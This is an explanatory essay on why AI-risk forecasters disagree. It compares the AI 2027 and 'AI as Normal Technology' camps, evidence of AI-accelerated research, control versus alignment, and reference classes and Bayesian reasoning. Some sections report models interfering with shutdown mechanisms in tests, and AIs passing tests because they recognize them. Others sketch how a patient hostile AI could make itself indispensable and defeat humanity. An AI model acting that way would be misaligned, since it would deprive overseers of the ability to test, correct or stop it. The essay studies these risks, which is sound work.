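LeCun expects AI to develop gradually enough for guardrails to keep up, and Yampolskiy doesn't. They disagree here about how fast AI will improve, not about what aims it will have. An AI with bad aims is much less dangerous if it develops slowly, if it can't overpower society, or if people correct it after its early failures. So two people can agree about an AI's likely aims and still disagree about how dangerous it would be.

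| | People can stop or correct the AI | People can't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Its aims suit people | A useful tool whose mistakes get fixed | People do well for as long as the AI wants them to |
| Its aims conflict with theirs | Fraud, break-ins and accidents, followed by repairs | People lose control, and perhaps their lives |

Suppose an engineer and a historian both give a 50% chance that an advanced AI's aims will conflict with ours. The engineer thinks such an AI would have a 60% chance of escaping human control, and the historian thinks 2%, so the engineer puts the chance of disaster at 30% and the historian at 1%. Even if the engineer proved that the AI's aims would conflict with ours, the historian's estimate would rise only to 2%.

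Speed matters because corrections take time. If people need two years to notice a dangerous fault, agree on a remedy and enforce it, they can make several corrections while AI improves over a decade, but none if it goes from manageable to unstoppable in six months.

### Two days without a disagreement

In July 2025, at a workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Thomas Larsen and Sayash Kapoor spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. Larsen co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Kapoor, with Narayanan, regards AI as a normal technology. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, joined the search. They found no such predictions, which surprised all three.

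Carlini then drafted a joint article from his conversations with both camps. Larsen, Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Lifland rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views. Asterisk published the article in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It is an informal adversarial collaboration that followed no fixed procedure and contains few probabilities.

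Several of its predictions concern "strong AGI", which the article defines as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans. The two sides agreed that:

- By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system could outscore human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably.
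- Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029. Early that year people will still do most jobs, and AIs won't be able to discover new science independently.
- Until strong AGI arrives, automating part of AI research will not speed up the whole dramatically, because something else will become the bottleneck.

Some of this agreement is limited, because someone who gives an event a 20% chance and someone who gives it 80% can both call it possible. The *AI 2027* team also agreed only narrowly about 2029. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, all later than their medians when they published the scenario that April.

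Both sides agree that alignment is unsolved and that, on the current path, AIs will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism therefore doesn't depend on AI being nice. They still call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk they discuss, because the argument for it rests on assumptions that may be false, in which case the true risk could be zero.

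### What still divided them

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can build strong AGI in the laboratory, for instance by making language models larger. They argue that an AI would have to learn from the real world, and that this would limit the pace of progress. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AIs fully automate AI research.

The two sides also disagree about whether safeguards other than alignment would work. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They favor audits, monitoring and giving each system only the access it needs. To stop fraudulent emails, for example, they would rely more on filters that scan incoming mail than on an AI that refuses to write the emails.

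AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts such controls for AI of roughly human ability, because they allow time to find something better. It argues they would fail against a superintelligence, and compares the problem to espionage. A shop can protect itself with good passwords, but an intelligence agency facing a hostile state also has to make sure its own staff aren't working for the enemy.

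The comparison is useful, but it supports both sides. Intelligence agencies vet their staff for loyalty, but they also limit what each person can see, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar limits for AI. The comparison also assumes that an AI would be as formidable as a hostile state, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

### How AI could speed up its own development

In a software-driven intelligence explosion, AIs doing AI research find better algorithms, which produce more capable AIs that do the next round of research faster. This doesn't require new chip factories, so it could take only months.

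Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on two opposing effects. Each improvement makes research faster but uses up one of the easier ideas. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI software takes 12 months and makes research twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. In theory, an unlimited number of doublings would fit within four years, so in reality something else would have to stop them. But if each doubling needs 2.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows down.

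AI Futures Project argues that slow adoption in the rest of the economy wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion, because AI companies are lightly regulated and skilled at using AI, so they can put a new model to work immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually rather than all at once. AI Futures Project accepts this but points out that exponential growth is also gradual in that sense and can still be very fast.

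### What could slow it down

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labor and experimental computing are about equally important. In symbols,

R = √(L × C)

Here R is the rate at which researchers improve the software, L is their labor and C is the computing power for experiments. If AI multiplies labor by 100 and computing power stays the same, the rate of improvement rises only tenfold. Other models predict a smaller increase. When experiments are large, AI research may be like a bakery that already uses its ovens day and night and can't bake more bread by hiring more bakers.

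Data could be another bottleneck. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a critic named Cindy Wu objects that much of the work is defining good measures of progress and building the data and exercises to train on. Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters a new video game. He also commissioned a study of public data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. But most of the gains came from filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers do that work, so perhaps AIs could do it too.

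I think this is a reasonable answer about capabilities, but none of Patel's measures shows whether a model cares about people. If AI speeds up only the research that is easy to score, capabilities could advance faster than alignment.

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the need for real-world feedback. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of improvement needed more driving on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Testing a drug or an economic policy is slow for similar reasons.

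AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars were delayed by how inefficiently machines learn, and future AIs may learn faster. The comparison makes human learning look faster than it is, because a teenager already has some 16 years of experience with moving objects and other people. Still, it shows that a driver doesn't need decades of practice on the road. Faster learning wouldn't remove every delay, since an AI would still have to wait for a drug trial to finish.

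Laboratory work and real-world use are also less separate than the dispute suggests. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, according to AI Futures Project, so a company whose AI is already widely used gets a great deal of real-world feedback without leaving the laboratory.

### Is AI research already speeding up?

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for evidence of acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

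Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is uncertain, and other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

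Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates how much AI must be helping. If software supplied half of the earlier progress and computing power the other half, software must now improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If software supplied two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. To be cautious, she uses a range of two to three. In her model, the speed of software progress grows with the square root of labor, so labor must have increased by a factor of four to nine. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, so she guesses that today's factor is around ten.

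Anthropic's staff informally put the factor at about 12. Their estimate isn't strong support, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

Cotra's calculation supports both sides. AI may have multiplied research labor by ten, but progress only doubled, so bottlenecks do limit it. Further acceleration depends on whether they get tighter. METR found nothing obvious that would stop it over the next year, and Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

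Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The joint article had warned that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic, and that information about capabilities needs to reach the public quickly. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but competition gave Anthropic a reason to hide the details both camps would most want to see.

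Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

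Both statements could be true. AI might help a great deal with each new model while the company's overall rate of progress stays the same, because other parts of the work get harder. The statements also serve different purposes, since companies use safety reports to justify releases and interviews to help promote them. At most, the public evidence supports a substantial acceleration of uncertain size at one leading company, and the picture at another is unclear.

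### The joint predictions a year later

The benchmark prediction looks sound so far, though its deadline hasn't arrived. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. One would expect this as models become too capable for their tests.

The prediction that research wouldn't accelerate dramatically before strong AGI already looks doubtful. Anthropic's safety policy counts a doubling of the pace, if AI plausibly caused it, as "dramatically accelerated progress". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. In an amended securities filing on 10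 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the acceleration several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. The *AI 2027* team had meanwhile moved their forecasts later, so both camps seem to have been too cautious about speed, as the forecasters in the 2022 tournament were.

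The prediction about new science is also in doubt. In 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A defender could say that mathematics may not count as science, or that the AI wasn't working independently because people had posed the problem. But the prediction was about early 2029, and this result already comes close to contradicting it.

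The results in mathematics helped change Patel's mind about how soon superintelligence could arrive. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AIs might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He concedes that AI is much better at proving things than at asking deep questions, but he thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and don't need a new theory.

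Patel also cites figures from the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the heaviest tenth of users among researchers increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. These figures are weaker evidence than METR's because spending measures how much researchers use AI, not how much faster they make discoveries.

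Patel had spent a year and a half arguing that models couldn't learn well enough on the job to replace people, so his change of mind carries more weight than a warning from someone who always expected an explosion. He still makes part of that argument, saying that AI is worse than people at almost everything and that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem can't be his video editor. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted such a gap between test scores and ordinary work.

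They also wrote in advance that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because they expect even rapidly improving AI to have slow effects. That is consistent, but it makes the view hard to test. They did say that their view would more likely be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, and that the field was nowhere close to this. If METR is right about Anthropic, their claim about how far away it was now looks wrong. Their main claim, that limits outside the laboratory will slow the effects of AI, is still open.

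### Could a hostile superintelligence defeat humanity?

Even a very fast intelligence explosion would be survivable if the resulting AI couldn't beat people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people get their power from tools, including AI. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and that good teams are already near that limit.

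AI Futures Project replies that nothing limits forecasting to the human level, since better forecasters or methods have appeared each time people thought someone was the best possible forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that human performance can rise, but they expect AI to keep raising it. Their argument is therefore more about whether people with AI tools can keep up with AI alone than about the limits of the brain.

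I think the best argument that humanity would win is that people start with nearly everything, including the power stations, the chip factories and the armies. They could also use other AIs for defense. A hostile AI would need electricity and repairs from the first day, and even with brilliant planning it couldn't predict how a war would go.

The strongest argument that humanity would lose relies on a patient AI rather than a surprise attack. The AI could make itself useful until governments, armies and AI companies depended on it, and wait for robots that could do its repairs. According to Patel, even Erdil, who predicted slower progress than Kokotajlo in their recent debate, expects AI to control robots at about human speed by next year for simple jobs such as folding laundry. The AI could also recruit people, as Spain did against the Inca. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in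 1532 with fewer than 200 men, and peoples who resented Inca rule then helped Spain conquer the empire.

Disease and civil war had already weakened the Incas, so a skeptic can fairly say that the Spanish didn't win through intelligence. But defensive AIs are less reliable than they seem, because if companies train their AIs in similar ways, the defenders may share the attacker's faults. Both sides of the joint article advise against trusting any of these AIs completely.

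The argument that AI would defeat humans is therefore stronger if people have already handed a lot over to AI than if the AI has to fight soon, while people still run most things. Christiano also worries about the coming year, and according to Mowshowitz, he sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

People may also be able to stop a dangerous AI but fail to do so because they are competing with one another. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research organization RAND, argues that humanity will benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful agency alongside it, and that arranging this requires enough stability among competing powers. An optimist who expects society to correct early failures is also assuming that rival governments will let each other pause to fix them.

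## Do the two sides differ over what counts as evidence?

Larsen and Kapoor couldn't find a near-term prediction on which they strongly disagreed. The forecasters in the 2023 collaboration understood each other's arguments but hardly changed their views. People who agree on most of the facts can still disagree because they reason from different starting points, or because they differ over what should change a person's mind.

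### Choosing a comparison

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often something happens in similar cases, and then adjust it. To judge whether a new restaurant will close within a year, they would first ask what share of new restaurants do. They call the set of similar cases, here new restaurants, a reference class. Nobody has seen a superintelligence arrive, so people have to choose which past events it most resembles.

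In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) worked out what several choices would imply for the chance of human extinction within 50 years of superhuman AI. The averages give less weight to cases that seemed less informative.

| Comparison | Average | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.7% | 67% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 6.3% |
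| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.06% |

Before considering any facts about AI, someone who bases their estimate of the risk on the arrival of humans puts it over a thousand times higher than someone who bases it on asteroids.

People also have to choose which cases to consider within each class. The concerned forecasters in the 2023 collaboration thought of the large mammals that humans wiped out. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, a skeptic called Blake thought of cockroaches, which people kill in their kitchens but have never tried to eradicate. For inventions, Freitas-Groff had no extinctions to count and used a standard formula for such cases. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the formula gives the next one a 0.5/(n + 1) chance of causing one. That is 4.5% if ten past inventions seemed threatening and 0.6% if 81 did, so the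 answer depends heavily on what counts as threatening.

Some experts expect AI to follow the pattern of slow technological change. They argue that most predictions of sudden upheaval have been wrong, and that forecasts based on base rates have done well where people could check the results. Others compare AI to a new species. They argue that a comparison helps only if it shares the feature that matters, and that no earlier invention made plans of its own.

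Critics call this exchange "reference-class tennis", because each side can always answer the other's comparison with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that the range is still informative. It runs from one in 10,000 to one in six for extinction by 2070, which makes the danger hard to dismiss but doesn't support treating disaster as the most likely outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They are right that the figures can't be precise, but a government that ignores the risk is acting as though the probability were close to zero, and it needs to justify that assumption too.

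Forecasters agree more when there are close historical precedents. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Industrial accidents and cyberattacks are precedents for such an event. Extinction has no precedent, and the experts' median forecast for it in the 2022 tournament was about eight times the superforecasters'. The survey and the tournament were four years apart and had different participants, so the contrast is only suggestive.

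### Why the same evidence can widen the gap

Bayes' rule describes how a consistent person should respond to evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of it if not)

Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, and a worried person puts it at 25%, or 1 to 3. Both accept a finding that is ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The skeptic's estimate rises to about 1% (10 to 999) and the worried person's to about 77% (10 to 3). The table shows how their estimates change with more independent findings of the same strength.

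| Findings | Skeptic | Worried person | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 76.9% | 75.9 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 97.1% | 88.0 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 99.7% | 49.7 |
| 4 | 90.9% | 99.97% | 9.1 |

The first finding triples the gap between their probabilities, although both people multiply their odds by ten. The worried person's odds remain 333 times the skeptic's at every stage. So if the two sides move further apart after an alarming incident, that doesn't show that either has ignored it.

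These two people do eventually agree, but only after four strong, independent findings, and by then the danger might be obvious to everyone. Four tests of one model that share a flaw would hardly count as four independent findings.

Reassuring evidence narrows the gap faster. A single finding that is ten times more likely if catastrophe is not coming than if it is would lower the worried person's estimate from 25% to 3.2% and the skeptic's to 0.01%. In the 2023 collaboration, the best crux likewise narrowed the gap mainly if METR found nothing. But evidence this reassuring is hard to get. If a safe AI always passes a test and a dangerous one passes nine times in ten because it recognizes the test, a pass lowers the worried person's estimate only to 23%.

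The example also assumes that both people agree on what the evidence means, but in the collaboration even people on the same side disagreed about this. If METR found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, Xander, a concerned participant, would be more worried because powerful AI would seem closer. Zoe, another concerned participant, would be slightly less worried because the finding would show that testers could catch such behavior. Participants may also have pictured different events when answering the same question, since someone who expects AI to be harmless will tend to imagine the mildest incident that fits its wording.

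*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's proof that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they have the same starting probabilities and if their current beliefs and their rationality are common knowledge between them. The two sides here have different starting probabilities, and the theorem gives no way to tell whose are right.

Opponents in other fields often fail to converge too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars asked said an adversarial collaboration had shifted their own or their opponents' beliefs, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some had learned when each theory held, without deciding that either was wrong.

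### How far to trust a long argument

Skeptics in the collaboration tended to distrust arguments with many steps, both because the probabilities multiply and because a word such as "intelligence" can change its meaning between steps, with no observation to correct the mistake. Blake said that reality usually overwhelms theory unless the theory has a firm basis, in mathematics for example. Scientists have a firm basis for estimating the risk of an asteroid impact larger than any they have observed, because they have recorded thousands of small ones and understand how size relates to frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

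The worried side can reply that something new has no track record, so people must reason from causes, and that expecting the future to resemble the past is also a theory. One concerned participant, Wesley, denied that the argument was long. In Wesley's version, people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

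Skeptics in 2023 also objected that nobody had demonstrated instrumental convergence in practice. Models have since interfered with shutdown mechanisms in tests. By the skeptics' own standard, this is some evidence for the theory, though the behavior has other possible explanations.

How much forecasters trust their own reasoning can affect their estimates more than new evidence about AI does. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* breaks the argument that AI will lead to disaster into 11 claims, which together give a 42.22% chance of disaster. It then lowers the estimate to 17.42% to allow for the possibility that this reasoning is wrong. An earlier version of the forecast made a much larger allowance, which cut the estimate by a factor of more than ten. Most of the increase since then came from dropping that method, and only a modest part came from new evidence.

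### Who has to prove what?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing their models openly takes something from people now, and should justify that with more than a forecaster's hunch. This is a strong principle, and most people would want it applied to fears they don't share. But Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.

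People who fear AI usually want its builders to prove that it is safe, as drug companies must do with their products. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that a cautious accountant planning for a toll bridge assumes half as many cars as expected will use it, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many. Similarly, predicting that AI will have modest effects may be cautious as a forecast but reckless as a basis for design.

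The two principles conflict less than they seem to, because how much evidence people need depends on what they propose. Requiring a safety test is far less restrictive than banning a technology, so it needs less evidence. A precaution can also create dangers, for instance by leaving powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, and its supporters have to account for those too.

Some skeptics in the collaboration didn't think their low forecasts justified inaction. One called a 1% risk high. Another wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance.

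### Listening to one's own side

Forecasters on each side of the collaboration expected to learn more from experts they trusted than from experts the other side trusted. The table shows how much they expected to learn, as a percentage of the maximum value of information.

| News by 2030 | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters become more worried | 1.15% | 0.43% |
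| Alignment researchers become less worried | 0% | 2.43% |

A skeptic called Gus said the alignment researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if their views didn't convince him now, he might not be convinced by a change in their views either.

Nobody can check every argument, so it is sensible to rely on people with good judgement, such as superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, or alignment researchers, who know the subject. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that short-term accuracy hardly correlates with views on long-term risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor show why a forecaster's record may be weak evidence of skill at estimating very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take on the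 order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better under a common scoring rule.

Alignment researchers' opinions have a different weakness as evidence, because they may not be independent. If the same essay persuaded ten researchers, their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than one researcher's opinion.

### Money, careers and loyalty

People may also believe what suits them and find the reasons afterwards, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Either side can make this accusation.

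Narayanan and Kapoor see reasons to suspect bias among the experts who worry about AI. They argue that people often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among colleagues who believe the same. They also argue that claiming a high chance of doom has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. Safety researchers also need funders who take the danger seriously, and a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it.

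Skeptics have interests too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, as a skeptic of futuristic predictions about AI. Meta builds AI, so it has an obvious reason to discourage fears that could lead to regulation. A researcher who has spent a career on AI may not want to believe that it could kill people, and the first person in a department to say so risks looking foolish.

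Direct evidence about motives is scarce. Truong and colleagues make no claims about why speakers argue as they do. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why their groups reasoned differently, but suggest professional training, personality and social incentives among the possible causes. They noticed that the skeptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early readers of the study guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences, but nobody tested either idea.

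One rough check on the role of financial interest is whether people's views change when their interests do. Hinton said he left his job at Google because of his concerns about AI. LeCun left Meta and is as unworried as before, though he now has his own AI company. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, is skeptical and doesn't work for an AI company. Three people can't settle the matter, but financial interest clearly doesn't explain every position. A suspicious motive is a reason to check someone's argument more carefully, but the argument may still be right.

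### Reporting ignorance separately

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for CSET, suggests that some of the disagreement comes from asking for a single probability. Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You could describe your chance of rolling a star in three ways:

- One side in six definitely has a star. Lohn calls this figure, 17%, the Belief in a star.
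- Four sides in six could have one. This figure, 67%, is its Plausibility.
- One in three of the sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable guess at the probability is 33%.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe happening. Here is how two groups might answer, using Lohn's invented numbers.

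| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

In this example, the probability of catastrophe is the evidence for it divided by all the evidence, for and against. The concerned group's probability is 250 times the skeptics', but both groups see the same small amount of evidence for catastrophe. They disagree about how much evidence there is against it, so arguing about the case for danger would waste their time. Lohn doesn't think the real groups were like this. Judging by their comments, the concerned participants probably did see more evidence for catastrophe than the skeptics did, but nobody asked them in a way that would show how much.

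The method's formula for probability can be misleading when there is little evidence. Someone with 0.1% evidence for catastrophe, none against it and 99.9% ignorance would get a probability of 100%. Combining experts' answers is also awkward. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn acknowledges that the rules sometimes give paradoxical results and that experts would still be guessing. But the difference between 32% and 3% shows how much information is lost when each expert gives only a single number, and asking them one more question could recover it.
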